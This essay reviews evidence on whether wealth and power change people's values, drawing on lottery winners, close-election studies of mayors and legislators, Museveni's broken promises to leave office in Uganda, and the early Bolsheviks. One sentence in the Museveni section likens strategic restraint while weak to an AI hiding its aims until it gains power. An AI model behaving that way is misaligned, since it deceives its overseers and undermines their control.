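The average also includes people who had already spent most of their prize. An earlier draft, *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), adjusted for this by assuming that winners spend 5% of a prize each year. The estimated effect on moral views then rises to 0.049 per $100,000 still in hand, and the upper end of the range rises to about 0.11, which is as large as the adjusted effect on tax views. People who had won since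 2005 were slightly more lenient than their comparison group, while earlier winners were slightly stricter. That difference is statistically significant, but it was one of 35 such comparisons, and one or two of them should be significant by chance. A temporary softening of morals while people are rich is therefore harder to rule out than a permanent one. It may also matter more for the comparison with rulers, who still hold their power when they misuse it.

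### The British winners who moved right

In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) found that British lottery winners tended to move to the right. They used a survey that interviews the same people every year, so they could compare a person's politics before and after a win. Among people who had not favoured the Conservatives the year before, 13% of non-winners switched to them, compared with nearly 18% of those who won more than £500. Larger wins went with larger shifts, mainly among men. Winners were also more likely to agree that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. Powdthavee concluded in the University of Warwick's *money matters* that "humans are creatures of flexible ethics".

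The British and Swedish studies both found that winners moved to the right, but the British effect was much larger. In their 2023 draft, Brännlund and colleagues converted the British estimate to their own scale and got 1.50 standard deviations per $100,000, nearly 70 times their Swedish figure. Yet the British prizes totaled only about £2 million. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that the average prize above £500 was about £2,700, which hardly changes anyone's stake in tax policy.

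Several things could explain the gap. With so little prize money in a study, a true effect of the Swedish size would be too small to detect, and an estimate usually has to be too high to be statistically significant. Timing probably contributes too, since the British respondents answered in the year they won, but the Swedish figure is only 0.056 even after adjusting for money already spent. The British survey also did not record how many tickets people bought. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the influence of fixed traits, such as a love of gambling, but not of something in a person's life that leads him both to gamble more and to move to the political right in the same year.

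The first few thousand pounds may also affect people far more than later ones. Brännlund and colleagues doubt this, because the formula for such an effect would give the last dollar of a $10,000 prize 170 times the effect of the last dollar of a $1.7 million prize. They also review a survey of 342 American winners, whose results are closer to the Swedish pattern. Those who won more were more in favor of abolishing the estate tax, but the researchers found no significant change on five other economic questions.

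Money most likely moves people slightly to the right, mostly on issues that affect their own wealth. Powdthavee and Oswald suggest that people vote from self-interest and then justify their choice in moral terms. The Swedish winners changed their minds about the tax but showed no detectable sign of this moral justification.

### How winners and heirs behave

Opinions are easy to express, so conduct is a stricter test. Power might loosen restraint by improving people's mood, since Sabey and colleagues linked the bold behaviour of powerful people to their good feelings. Money has little effect on mood. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) found that $100,000 raised Swedish winners' life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign of fading many years later. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller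 and could have been due to chance. Winners judge their lives to be better, mainly because of their finances, but do not seem to feel very different from day to day.

Lottery winners also don't commit noticeably more or fewer crimes. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) linked Swedish lottery records to convictions and American ones to imprisonment. Wealth could reduce crime, because it lessens the need to steal and gives people more to lose, or increase it, because it pays for drugs and may make people readier to take risks. In Sweden, winning $100,000 raised the chance of a conviction within seven years by an estimated 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.77%, but this increase could be due to chance. The effect on being suspected of a crime was also close to zero, so winners are not offending more and avoiding conviction by hiring better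 lawyers. In the American data, which include more than a million winners, the effect on imprisonment was also positive but statistically insignificant.

Cesarini and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether money *prevents* crime, and they could rule out any reduction larger than 0.11 points. The possible increase in crime matters more for whether money corrupts people. If the margin of error is about equal on both sides, the true effect could be an increase of nearly half a point, or about an eighth of the normal rate. Crime also measures how people behave under threat of punishment, because the police can arrest a lottery winner as easily as anyone else.

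The clearest change in conduct is that people work less. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, estimated that each extra $100 reduces a Swedish winner's lifetime earnings by about $11. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen found a similar tendency among American heirs in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), named after Andrew Carnegie's warning that large inheritances sap heirs' energy. Single people who inherited more than $150,000 were about four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who inherited less than $25,000. Inheritance is a weaker test than a lottery, since heirs can often expect the money and those who inherit a fortune grew up differently from those who inherit a little. Neither study shows that people came to value work less, since many may have wanted to stop for years and could now afford to.

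Some people spend much of a windfall on others. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) followed 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity. The researchers asked half of them to post their spending on Twitter and half to keep it private. Both groups were about equally generous, so a wish to look good does not seem to explain the result.

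These people and their situation were unusual, though. Big Think reports that they had answered an advertisement on the social media channels of the conference organisation TED and had to spend all the money within three months. Someone who cannot save the money gives up less by sharing it, and spending that benefits others can also benefit the spender.

*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports an experiment in which generosity held up less well. People promised part of a possible lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. When the prize was €5, many offered all of it. As the prize rose to €100 and then €1,000, the share they offered fell and the promises to give everything disappeared. People still offered about 20% of €1,000, and the number who offered exactly half hardly changed. An observer who had seen only the €5 version would have badly overestimated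 how selfless these people were. Their values need not have changed as the prize grew, because giving away a month's pay is a much bigger sacrifice than giving away €5.

### Windfalls and the next generation

Money seems to affect character more when it reaches people in childhood. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing the profits among all adult members of the tribe, whatever their income. Researchers were already following local children, both Cherokee and not. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, found that children whose families received the payments became more conscientious and agreeable and had fewer emotional and behavioural problems. The children who started out worst off gained most, and relations with their parents also improved.

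Earlier work on the same payments had found less minor crime among the young. But Cesarini and colleagues point out that the casino also brought jobs, so the payments may not fully explain the difference. In Sweden, where only the money changed, parents' lottery prizes had no detectable effect on their children's convictions. If the money did cause the Cherokee result, it changed values for the better during the years when character forms. That is little evidence about whether an adult's settled values would survive a windfall.

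In 1832 the state of Georgia held a lottery to give away land taken from the Cherokee. In *Wealth, Slaveownership, and Fighting for the Confederacy* (2019), Hall, Huff and Kuriwaki traced the families of winners and losers. By 1850 the winners' households owned more slaves than the losers' did, and in the Civil War the winners' sons were more likely to fight for the Confederacy. Rich families had good reason to leave the fighting to others, so Hall and colleagues conclude that owning slaves gave these families a larger stake in the war's outcome.

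That would be a change of interests, as with the Swedes and the wealth tax. But the sons had also grown up in households with more slaves, and may have learned to believe in slavery more firmly than their neighbours did. The lottery shows that the windfall mattered, but not whether it changed the sons' interests or their beliefs. Families that won the lottery but lost their slaves before the war could help separate the two. If their sons still enlisted at a higher rate, a financial stake in slavery could not be the reason.

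The fathers' conduct is easier to interpret, because slavery was legal and respectable among white Georgians long before the draw, and the winners could now afford to enslave more people. The windfall did great harm without anyone's values having to change, because the law let people buy nearly complete power over others.

Modern winners cannot buy anything similar. Most are not very rich, since $100,000 spread over 20 years adds only about $6,000 a year to a household's income, and just eight prizes in the Swedish survey exceeded a million dollars. Winners can retire early, move to a better street or hire a cleaner, but the cleaner can quit, the neighbours can complain and the police can still arrest them.

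## Politicians who win office and stay in it

Unlike lottery winners, elected officials decide who gets a road contract, a permit or a job, and voters can usually remove them only once every few years. But people do not win office at random. Candidates who win easily may be richer, more charming or less scrupulous than those who lose badly, and any of these differences could explain how the winners behave afterwards.

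### Winning by a few votes

Very close elections are more like a lottery. When a mayor wins by 20 votes out of 5,000, rain on polling day could have changed the result. Economists compare narrow winners with narrow losers in such elections. They call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in some outcome where the margin of victory passes zero.

Researchers can partly check whether chance decided these races. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) compared Italian mayors who had narrowly won another term with newcomers who had narrowly beaten an incumbent. The two groups had similar political experience, although the re-elected mayors were older on average. Incumbents also didn't win by tiny margins suspiciously often, as they might have if they could rig close races.

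But losing an election can also change someone's life, and a simple comparison of winners with losers counts the effects of losing as effects of winning. Fafchamps addressed this problem by studying politicians' relatives in the Philippines, using records of 20 million people. Relatives of politicians in office tended to have better-paid occupations than relatives of people who would win the next election, but relatives of narrow losers had worse ones. Schaerer and colleagues identified the same weakness in laboratory experiments that compare powerful people only with powerless ones.

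### Returning favours

Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, found that holding office made Zambian politicians more reciprocal, meaning more inclined to return favours. They recruited politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election and had them play games that measured reciprocity. In a typical game of this kind, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Most studies of politicians instead measure what they do with their office, which depends on their opportunities as well as their values.

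This is some of the better evidence that office changes people, because the politicians made these choices outside their official work. Defeat may still have made the losers less willing to return favours. A stronger sense of reciprocity is also not necessarily a moral decline. It can lead a councillor to keep a bargain with a rival, repay a village's support with a clinic, or repay a bribe. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues observed corrupt reciprocity in a game played in northern Mozambique. Citizens sent bribes to the local leaders whom the researchers had seen taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour.

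Ideally, researchers would measure the same people before and after they first won office. The panels that now follow politicians over several years tend to start too late. *Comparison of altruistic, egoistic, and scientific appeals in the recruitment of politicians* (2026), for example, describes a Finnish panel that recruits from the country's 8,859 municipal councillors, all of whom have already won a seat.

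Stadelmann studied Swiss members of parliament who moved from the lower house to the upper house, and found that their voting shifted to fit what the public expects of the new office. Because the same people voted in both houses, selection cannot explain the change. The new role seems enough to explain it, without any change in their values.

Politicians may also differ from other people mainly in what they believe. Brunetti and Pourieux (2025), in *Representative Policy-Makers?*, asked French politicians and non-politicians to set tax rates for other people in an experiment. The politicians thought citizens wanted lower taxes, and were more confident about it. Once Brunetti and Pourieux allowed for these beliefs, the two groups behaved much the same.

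### How fast winners get rich

India requires candidates to disclose their assets, so researchers can see how much richer politicians become between elections. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compared winners of state elections with runners-up who stood again in the same constituency. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5% a year faster, and the difference held in close elections. Over a five-year term, this would leave a winner roughly 15 to 25% richer than a runner-up who started with the same amount.

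The gain was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers. In an earlier draft, Fisman and colleagues put the advantage for ministers at 13 to 29 percentage points a year, and found that it accounted for the winners' overall gain. Ordinary legislators had also won an election and had the status of office, but did not get unusually rich. This suggests that opportunity matters more than any general effect of power on character, although the politicians who became ministers may already have been greedier or more talented. In the same draft, they also found that the benefit of winning was concentrated among incumbents, because incumbents who lost did badly, so part of the gap between winners and losers is the cost of losing office.

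An average can also hide large differences between politicians. In *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, Bhavnani found a similar gain of 4 to 6% a year but judged that only 4 to 9% of winners had become richer than they could have legitimately. He called his results "modest and statistically fragile".

Research on civil servants can compare the same person before and after a move to a more powerful post. *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (Chaudhary and Yuan, 2021) tracked senior Indian officials on fixed salaries and found that their assets grew in value 10% a year faster after a transfer to an important ministry. A lifelong love of money may explain why an official sought the transfer, but it cannot explain why the official's wealth grew faster afterward. In Sweden, by contrast, *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System* (Berg, 2020) found that members of parliament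 gain mostly from their official pay. If office itself made people greedy, Swedish politicians would presumably want more money too, but they have fewer ways to get it unnoticed.

### The last term in Brazil

Brazilian mayors can serve at most two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can run for re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used this difference to study how the prospect of re-election affects theft. In their model, each mayor is either honest or corrupt and never changes type.

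Suppose a corrupt mayor expects to collect 50 in bribes in a second term and values the prestige of office at 30. If he discounts the future by 10%, re-election is worth 0.9 × (50 + 30) = 72. In his first term he will refuse a bribe of 60 if taking it would lose him re-election, but he will accept the same bribe in his second term. Voters who see only his first term cannot tell him from an honest mayor. If half of all new mayors are honest and 60% of the corrupt ones behave well in their first term, voters will re-elect 50 honest mayors for every 30 corrupt ones.

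To test the model, Ferraz and Finan used reports from a federal programme that chose towns by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. In the term from 2001 to 2004, first-term mayors misused 27% less than second-term mayors. The average second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more. Ferraz and Finan found similar results when they compared towns where the incumbent had barely won with towns where the incumbent had barely lost.

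Several details suggest that weaker sanctions explain this better than a change in the mayors. First-term and second-term mayors differed little where there were local media or public prosecutors. They also differed less in the kinds of mismanagement that voters rarely notice, as expected if fear of voters restrained first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan could not entirely rule out that mayors learn to steal over time, but second-term mayors still stole more than first-term mayors with as much political experience.

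But the gap has varied. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used GPT-4 to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015 (about 185,000 pages). Auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find corruption under first-term mayors. The difference in the share of money involved was much smaller than Ferraz and Finan found, and chance could explain it. In close elections, none of the differences was statistically significant.

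Dahis and colleagues confirmed the original pattern for 2003 and 2004, found almost no gap from 2005 to 2012, and then found a large one from 2013 to 2015. The courts are one likely reason. Mayors who won in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those who won in 2000, and the risk fell again for those who won in 2012. When both first- and second-term mayors risked prosecution, it mattered less that second-term mayors no longer had to face voters. The growth of the Workers' Party may also have contributed, because the party recruited many new candidates quickly and may have screened them poorly. Both explanations could hold without second-term mayors having become worse people.

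Second-term mayors may still differ from first-term ones because they have won twice. *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior* avoids this problem by following the same American state legislators over time. Once they could no longer run for re-election, they sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. But elections do not seem to affect everything politicians do. *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* reports a three-year survey in which more than 1,500 elected politicians chose between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem. Their choices did not depend on how soon they faced an election, perhaps because voters would not hold them to a survey answer.

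### Another term in Italy

Coviello and Gagliarducci studied whether time in office has an effect of its own. Italian firms bid for public works by offering a discount on a price set by the town's engineer, so a smaller discount means a higher cost to the town. The researchers matched each auction from 2000 to 2005 with the mayor then in office. Their close-election comparison covered 12,687 auctions under 2,268 mayors.

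The first comparison cannot easily distinguish growing ties from weaker sanctions, because only 24 of the 1,737 mayors past their first term could run again. A second comparison is more useful. In March 1993 Italy limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms they had already won. Mayors who first took office just before the reform could therefore serve one more term than those who first took office just after it. This comparison is mainly between second-term and third-term mayors, and the great majority of both groups were in their last permitted term.

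| Effect of one more term | Close elections | 1993 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | −11.5% | −16.7% |
| Winning discount | −5.7% | −9.9% |
| Chance that a firm from the region wins | +5% | no clear effect |
| Largest share of contracts won by one firm | +25.6% | +36.7% |

All these figures are changes relative to the average, so a 5.7% fall in the discount is less than one percentage point. Coviello and Gagliarducci estimate that the average project of €540,000 cost about €3,426 more, or 0.6%. The repeated wins by the same firms are more striking than this added cost.

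Better work seems unlikely to explain the higher prices paid under experienced mayors. Each extra term added about a month to delays, and towns with longer-serving mayors also paid more for standardized goods and services, whose quality varies less. Weaker sanctions do not explain the pattern well either, because mayors who could not run again attracted about 10% more bidders than those who could, other things being equal. This is perhaps because many still had careers to protect. About 46% later won another post in the same town government, such as a council seat.

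That leaves growing ties with contractors, the explanation Coviello and Gagliarducci prefer, although they have no direct evidence that any mayor broke the law. In their model, some mayors and firms are willing to collude from the start but have to find each other. If 30% of firms are willing and a corrupt mayor gets to know one new firm each term, the chance that he has found a partner is 30% in the first term, 51% in the second and 66% in the third. His conduct therefore gets worse over time without any change in his values. Mayors also appoint the officials who run the auctions, and with each extra term a single official handled a larger share of them.

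Relationships can change people as well as give them opportunities. If holding office makes Italian mayors more reciprocal, as it did Zambian politicians, they will find it harder to turn away a contractor who has helped them for eight years than a stranger. The auction records cannot show whether this happened.

### Whether dishonest candidates do better

Italian voters seem to remove some of the worse mayors. Across all elections, an additional term in office was associated with 9% fewer bidders for contracts, compared with 11.5% fewer in close races. Coviello and Gagliarducci think the overall figure is smaller because mayors who manage contracts well are more likely to win re-election.

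A study of Spanish mayors suggests the opposite. Janezic and Gallego (2020) offered mayors a report on survey results, but only if they flipped a coin and said it landed heads. Nobody else saw the coin. For example, if 70 out of 100 mayors say heads, about 20 of the 50 or so who got tails must have lied. Janezic and Gallego found that a large proportion had lied, especially in the two major parties, and that truthful mayors were less likely to win the next election.

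The second finding is much less secure than the first. A mayor who reports heads may have been lucky, so the test can estimate how many mayors lied but not which ones. Mayors from large parties might also win re-election for reasons unrelated to lying. The political scientist Erik Gahner Larsen has criticized the statistics behind the result and accused the paper's reviewers of carelessness.

Voters sometimes choose selfish people on purpose. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes laboratory elections in which representatives decided how much to contribute to a common fund. After the first game, representatives who won re-election had contributed less than those who lost. Some voters may want a representative who holds back, because that can force other people to make up the difference. But players who had pledged to be fair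 gave 79% of their votes to fair candidates, while those who had pledged to be selfish gave 71% of theirs to selfish ones.

Politicians also select themselves by deciding whether to run again. In *Financial disclosure and political selection*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019) studied Indian state elections, which fall in different years in different states. They found that once candidates had to disclose their assets, the share of incumbents who left politics rose by 13 percentage points, and those who stayed were more likely to win. If the people who left had the most to hide, the earlier comparison of winners' and losers' wealth probably understates how much some politicians took, because it includes only those willing to disclose their assets twice.

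## Museveni of Uganda and other long-serving rulers

Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since January 1986. Brazilian mayors must step down after two consecutive terms, but Uganda's parliament has repealed the rules that would have made Museveni leave office. His early speeches and his movement's first decrees survive, so we can compare what he said on taking power with his conduct over the next forty years. We can't observe how he would have behaved if he had lost his war, but the record makes some explanations of his conduct more plausible than others.

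### What he said in 1986

Museveni's new party won a single seat in Uganda's 1980 election. He called the vote rigged and started a guerrilla war, and five years later his fighters captured the capital, Kampala.

Daily Monitor's *Museveni 24 Years Later* reprints the speech Museveni gave at his swearing-in on 29 January 1986. He called democracy the first point of his programme and a right of the people, "not a favour from any government". He said no regime had a right to kill citizens or beat them at roadblocks, and that his army had executed five of its own soldiers for killing people. He disliked being called "Excellency". He also promised security for every person, and said anyone who threatened it "must be smashed without mercy".

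In his best-known remark, Museveni blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". *Long-Serving African Presidents Say the People Want Them to Stay On* (Dulani, 2021) says he made this remark at his first inauguration, but it does not appear in the printed speech. A BBC profile, republished by Capital FM as *He once criticised African leaders who cling to power* (2026), traces the wording to a collection of his writing from 1986.

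In his first decade, Museveni partly lived up to these words. *From Fundamental Change to No Change*, by the political scientist William Muhumuza, describes elected village councils, a cabinet that included members of the old parties, a human rights commission and wide consultation over a new constitution. The economy grew by more than 6% a year and HIV rates fell. But Museveni also confined the parties' activities to their head offices, and he held no presidential election until 1996.

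### Four promises to leave

Museveni has often said when he would leave office. The Ugandan newspaper The Observer has collected these promises, each of which he broke or reinterpreted as the date approached.

| Year | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | An interim government of at most four years | January 1990 | He enlarged the governing council in 1989 and stayed |
| 1995 | To leave public life at 55 | About 1999 | He ran again in 2001 |
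| 2001 | To serve a last term | 2006 | Parliament lifted the term limit in 2005 |
| 2012 | Not to be president after 75 | About 2019 | Parliament lifted the age limit in 2017 |

Museveni maintains that he kept the first promise. He wrote that the 1986 group was to govern for four years, and that by the end of that time "a new group had come in". The new group was the enlarged council, which came from indirect elections, while Museveni remained president throughout. According to Muhumuza, the law reserved 68 of the council's 280 seats for presidential appointees.

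The 1995 constitution then limited presidents to two five-year terms. The years Museveni had already served did not count, so the limit would not affect him until 2006. In his 2001 manifesto, he said he was standing for "the last presidential term", partly to put in place "mechanisms for an orderly succession". Mpagi (2012), in *What Has Sustained Museveni for Over Quarter a Century?*, reports that uneasy colleagues had demanded that he state clearly that this term would be his last.

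As the date approached, Museveni dropped ministers who opposed a third term. According to a book quoted in The Independent, a Ugandan news magazine, he also moved the Speaker of parliament, who had advised against the amendment, to the post of attorney general. Muhumuza writes that 223 of the 333 members of parliament each received five million shillings to support the change.

The EastAfrican's *To Ugandans waiting for Museveni to leave* (2012) quotes Museveni as saying that his 1986 remark was a criticism of "leaders who stay in power without the mandate of the people". The remark as usually quoted contains no such condition, and he had himself governed for ten years without a presidential election. He has also given other reasons for staying in power. NDTV reported that at a rally in 2016 he asked how he could leave a banana plantation that had just started bearing fruit.

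### Opponents, and the election of 2026

Kizza Besigye was Museveni's doctor during the guerrilla war. In 1999 he wrote a paper arguing that the movement had gone astray, and the army prepared to discipline him. He ran for president in 2001 and officially lost to Museveni by 69.3% to 27.8%. In 2005 the government suspected that High Court judges would grant bail to members of Besigye's party whom it had accused of armed rebellion, and commandos surrounded the court. In 2024 Besigye disappeared in Nairobi and appeared in a Ugandan military court four days later. He denies the treason charges. The Observer's *Inside Besigye's battle to recover* (2026) reports that he collapsed in the dock on 29 July 2026 while protesting about the conduct of his trial.

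The singer Bobi Wine (Robert Kyagulanyi) became Museveni's main challenger after Besigye. In the January 2026 election, Museveni officially won 71.65% of the vote and Wine 24.7% (Michigan Public, 2026). Wine rejected the result and said he was in hiding after police raided his home. A UN report said security forces had used live ammunition to disperse peaceful gatherings and abducted opposition members. *Ugandan Leader Museveni Defends About 40 Years In Office* (Sahara Reporters, 2026) recounts an interview in which Museveni said "the beating was a mistake". He defended an internet shutdown as a temporary measure against criminals who wanted to destabilise the country.

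Repression increased after the vote. In June soldiers closed the country's main independent media group. By August at least five senior opposition figures, including Wine, had fled abroad, according to The Observer's *Why key opposition figures fled Uganda* (2026). The Human Rights Foundation reports that Museveni called the presumption of innocence a foreign, colonial concept that Uganda should abolish.

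Some of this is not good evidence about Museveni himself. His son, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, is the army chief who ordered many of the recent arrests. Associated Press' *Uganda's president Museveni sworn in for seventh consecutive term* (2026) describes the son as the country's de facto leader, on whom his 81-year-old father increasingly relies. Earlier judgements were more mixed. The International Crisis Group's *Uganda* (2012) found most Ugandans better off than when Museveni took over. It described a slow shift to personal rule based on patronage, but without his predecessors' brutal repression.

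### Whether his aims changed

Muhumuza thinks Museveni's early restraint was tactical. In 1986 Museveni had little support in much of the country, faced two established parties and needed money from foreign donors who wanted reform. Village councils and an inclusive cabinet helped with all three problems. By 1996 he had a strong army and a rural following, so he needed the councils and the cabinet less. If Muhumuza is right, Museveni aimed to keep power from the start, and good conduct served that aim only while he was weak. His case would then resemble what Soares and Yudkowsky fear from AI.

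But Muhumuza infers the motive largely from the benefit, and a sincere democrat would have gained the same support from the same reforms. The best evidence that Museveni was sincere is a private conversation. Retired Major John Kazoora told Mpagi that soon after the victory, Museveni asked his comrades how long they should stay in power. When some suggested four years, he objected that two would be enough. He had little to gain by proposing this to his own officers, unless he was testing their ambitions. However, Kazoora had joined the opposition by the time he told the story, and former comrades told The EastAfrican that Museveni was the one who wanted four years.

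A third possibility is that he meant his promises when he made them. Each concerned a date four to seven years away, and people often give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose leaving on time would earn him a reputation worth 100 some years later, while staying would be worth 60 at once, and he counts anything in the future at half its value. Years before the date, leaving is worth 50 to him and staying 30, so he honestly promises to go. When the date comes, leaving is still worth 50 but staying is now worth 60, so he breaks his promise even though his values haven't changed.

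If Museveni intended to leave, he should still have prepared for it, but Mpagi found no plans for a succession ten years after the manifesto that had promised them. This makes his later promises look less sincere, but it is weaker evidence about whether he was sincere in 1986.

Leaving office has probably also become more dangerous. A president who has jailed his rivals has reason to fear what they would do in office, and Uganda had changed presidents eight times in its first 25 years of independence. Museveni denies that this worries him. "I have got a very safe address; I can go," he said in Kashaka (2025), *I have no problem leaving power, says Museveni*. A ruler would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. But fear of his opponents cannot explain why he began to persecute them, and he created much of the danger himself.

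In *What is Africa's problem?*, the journalist Andrew Mwenda (2021) gives circumstances a larger role. He believes Museveni was sincere but misunderstood the continent's problem. In his view, rulers respond to the societies they govern, and their personalities matter only marginally. Uganda's history offers some support for this. The International Crisis Group recounts that Milton Obote and Idi Amin also began with broad coalitions and later turned to patronage and coercion. However, Mwenda is a friend and ally of Museveni's son, and blaming circumstances suits the family. Other African presidents have also left on time, including Festus Mogae of Botswana, who handed over power in 2008 after ten years, and Patrice Talon of Benin, who stepped down in 2026 after two terms.

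Selection matters in at least one way, since only an unusually determined politician answers the loss of an election by starting a war with 27 guns. (Flattery may have misled him too, but it can hardly explain a payment to members of parliament.)

Museveni's values may have changed, but the record can be explained without assuming they did. If they did, the change began early, because he broke the first promise, or at least its spirit, after three years. In his 1986 speech he also committed himself both to democracy and to crushing threats to security, and these commitments later came into conflict. By 2026 he was treating opposition leaders as such a threat. He may have come to care less about democracy, or he may always have been ready to sacrifice it once someone had a real chance of replacing him.

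### How rulers gather power

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz studied how dictators since the Second World War have gained power over their own supporters. They scored each regime year by year on eight signs of personal rule, such as whether the dictator personally controlled the security services, promoted officers for loyalty or chose the leaders of the ruling party.

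In their account, a new dictator depends on the group that put him in power, whose members can threaten to remove him if he takes too much. The threat works only if they can act together. When they are divided, he can buy off some and dismiss others, and each success makes the next one easier. His personal power can therefore grow for years even if he becomes no more ambitious.

Before the 2001 election, some senior members of Museveni's movement wanted another candidate, while others thought they could persuade him to leave office. They settled for a sentence in his manifesto promising that he would. By the time he broke that promise, he could drop the ministers who objected. Dropping such people also removes those who might have held him to his earlier values, so it is hard to tell whether he acted differently because he had changed or because the people around him had.

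### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson argue that power can change a leader's personality. In *Hubris Syndrome* (2009) they listed 14 symptoms, including treating advice with contempt, identifying oneself with the nation and believing oneself accountable only to history or God. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one that belongs to no other recognised disorder. The symptoms must appear after the leader gains power, and they usually fade after the leader loses it.

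Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and concluded that George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair had developed hubris syndrome. Most of the leaders they reviewed had not, so even by their account great power does not usually have this effect.

There are good reasons to doubt the diagnosis. Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and public conduct, and they knew how each leader's decisions had turned out. Confidence that people would call resolve after a victory looks like a symptom after a failed war. Owen had also led a party that opposed Thatcher's government. Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to offer professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. It adopted the rule after a magazine polled psychiatrists about the presidential candidate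 Barry Goldwater.

Museveni's case shows how easily an observer could mistake an old trait for one acquired in power. When he called himself the "old man who has saved the country" in 2016, he seemed to show several of the symptoms. But he had already told Ugandans in his first speech as president, "We have never made a mistake either in strategy or tactical calculation."

### The rulers who last

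In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden compared many countries over several decades and found that the longer a dictator had been in office, the worse economic growth and institutions tended to be. They suggest that long-serving dictators find it increasingly difficult to carry out sound economic policies.

An ageing or badly informed ruler can ruin an economy with the best intentions, so bad results do not show that a ruler has bad values. Not every long rule follows the pattern, either. Reuters' *Uganda's President Museveni sworn in for seventh term* (2026) reported that Uganda's economy was on course for double-digit growth as oil production began, forty years after Museveni took power.

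Mogae described a similar decline in DW's *Africa's authoritarian leaders* (2017). He said some African leaders do relatively well for 10 or 15 years and then get worse, like ageing boxers, while others "were not good in the first place". The decline may be real, but the same pattern could arise solely because rulers who last are not typical of those who start. Suppose all rulers are equally able, and an economy grows by 4% a year in a lucky decade and not at all in an unlucky one. If the unlucky rulers lose power after their first decade, every survivor has a record of 4%. In the second decade half of the survivors are unlucky, so the survivors' average falls to 2%. Growth has halved although no ruler has become less able, and comparing each ruler with his own earlier record does not remove the problem.

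The comparison is distorted further because rulers who are willing to leave tend to drop out of it. Suppose 30 of 100 new rulers would do almost anything to stay. If 80% of those 30 are still in office after ten years, compared with 20% of the other 70, the remaining rulers are 24 determined ones and 14 others. The determined share has risen from 30% to 63%. Mogae left after ten years, so we don't know how he would have governed in his thirtieth.

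## The Bolsheviks in power, 1917 to 1921

The Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that seized power in Russia in November 1917, left a fuller record of their early promises than Museveni, whose promises fill a few speeches. Their leader, Vladimir Lenin, wrote a detailed plan of government only weeks before they took power. Within four years, he and his colleagues had reversed most of it. Some of the many observers who shared their aims wrote down what they saw.

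### What the Bolsheviks promised

Lenin set out his plan in *The State and Revolution* (1917), which he wrote while hiding from the Provisional Government that had ruled since the tsar fell in March. His model was the Paris Commune of 1871, a workers' government that held the city for about ten weeks. Voters would elect all officials and could dismiss them at any time, and no official would earn more than an ordinary worker. Armed citizens would replace the army. Lenin thought this was practical because he believed administration had become simple enough for anyone who could read to do it.

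Lenin accepted that workers would need a state for a while to keep down their former exploiters. But the exploiters were a small minority, so he expected this to involve "far less bloodshed" than earlier rulers had caused by holding down the majority. He expected the state to wither away as ordinary people took over the work of governing.

The Bolsheviks wanted power to pass to the soviets, councils that workers, soldiers and peasants had elected across Russia. They also demanded a Constituent Assembly, a parliament that would write a constitution. Rosa Luxemburg noted in *The Russian Revolution*, written in a German prison in 1918, that the Bolsheviks had fiercely attacked the Provisional Government for delaying the Assembly.

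They also opposed the death penalty. In *Down with the Death Penalty!*, Yuliy Martov (1918) recalled seeing Lenin, Leon Trotsky and four other future Bolshevik leaders raise their hands against it at a socialist congress in Copenhagen in 1910. In July 1917 they protested when the government restored it for soldiers at the front. Martov led the Mensheviks, a rival Marxist party, but he was describing public acts that many others had witnessed.

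On 8 November, the day after the seizure of power, the new rulers kept two of their promises through decrees of the Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets. The *Decree on Abolishment of Capital Punishment* (1917) ended the death penalty at the front, the only place where it still applied. The *Decree on the Land* (1917) took the landlords' estates without compensation and put local committees and soviets in charge of them until the Constituent Assembly met.

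### Four years of reversals

A day later, the Council of People's Commissars' *Decree on the Press* (1917) imposed the first restriction, allowing the government to close newspapers that called for open resistance, spread sedition through slander or encouraged crime. Lenin signed it with a promise to repeal it once "normal conditions of social life" returned, but censorship in some form lasted until 1990.

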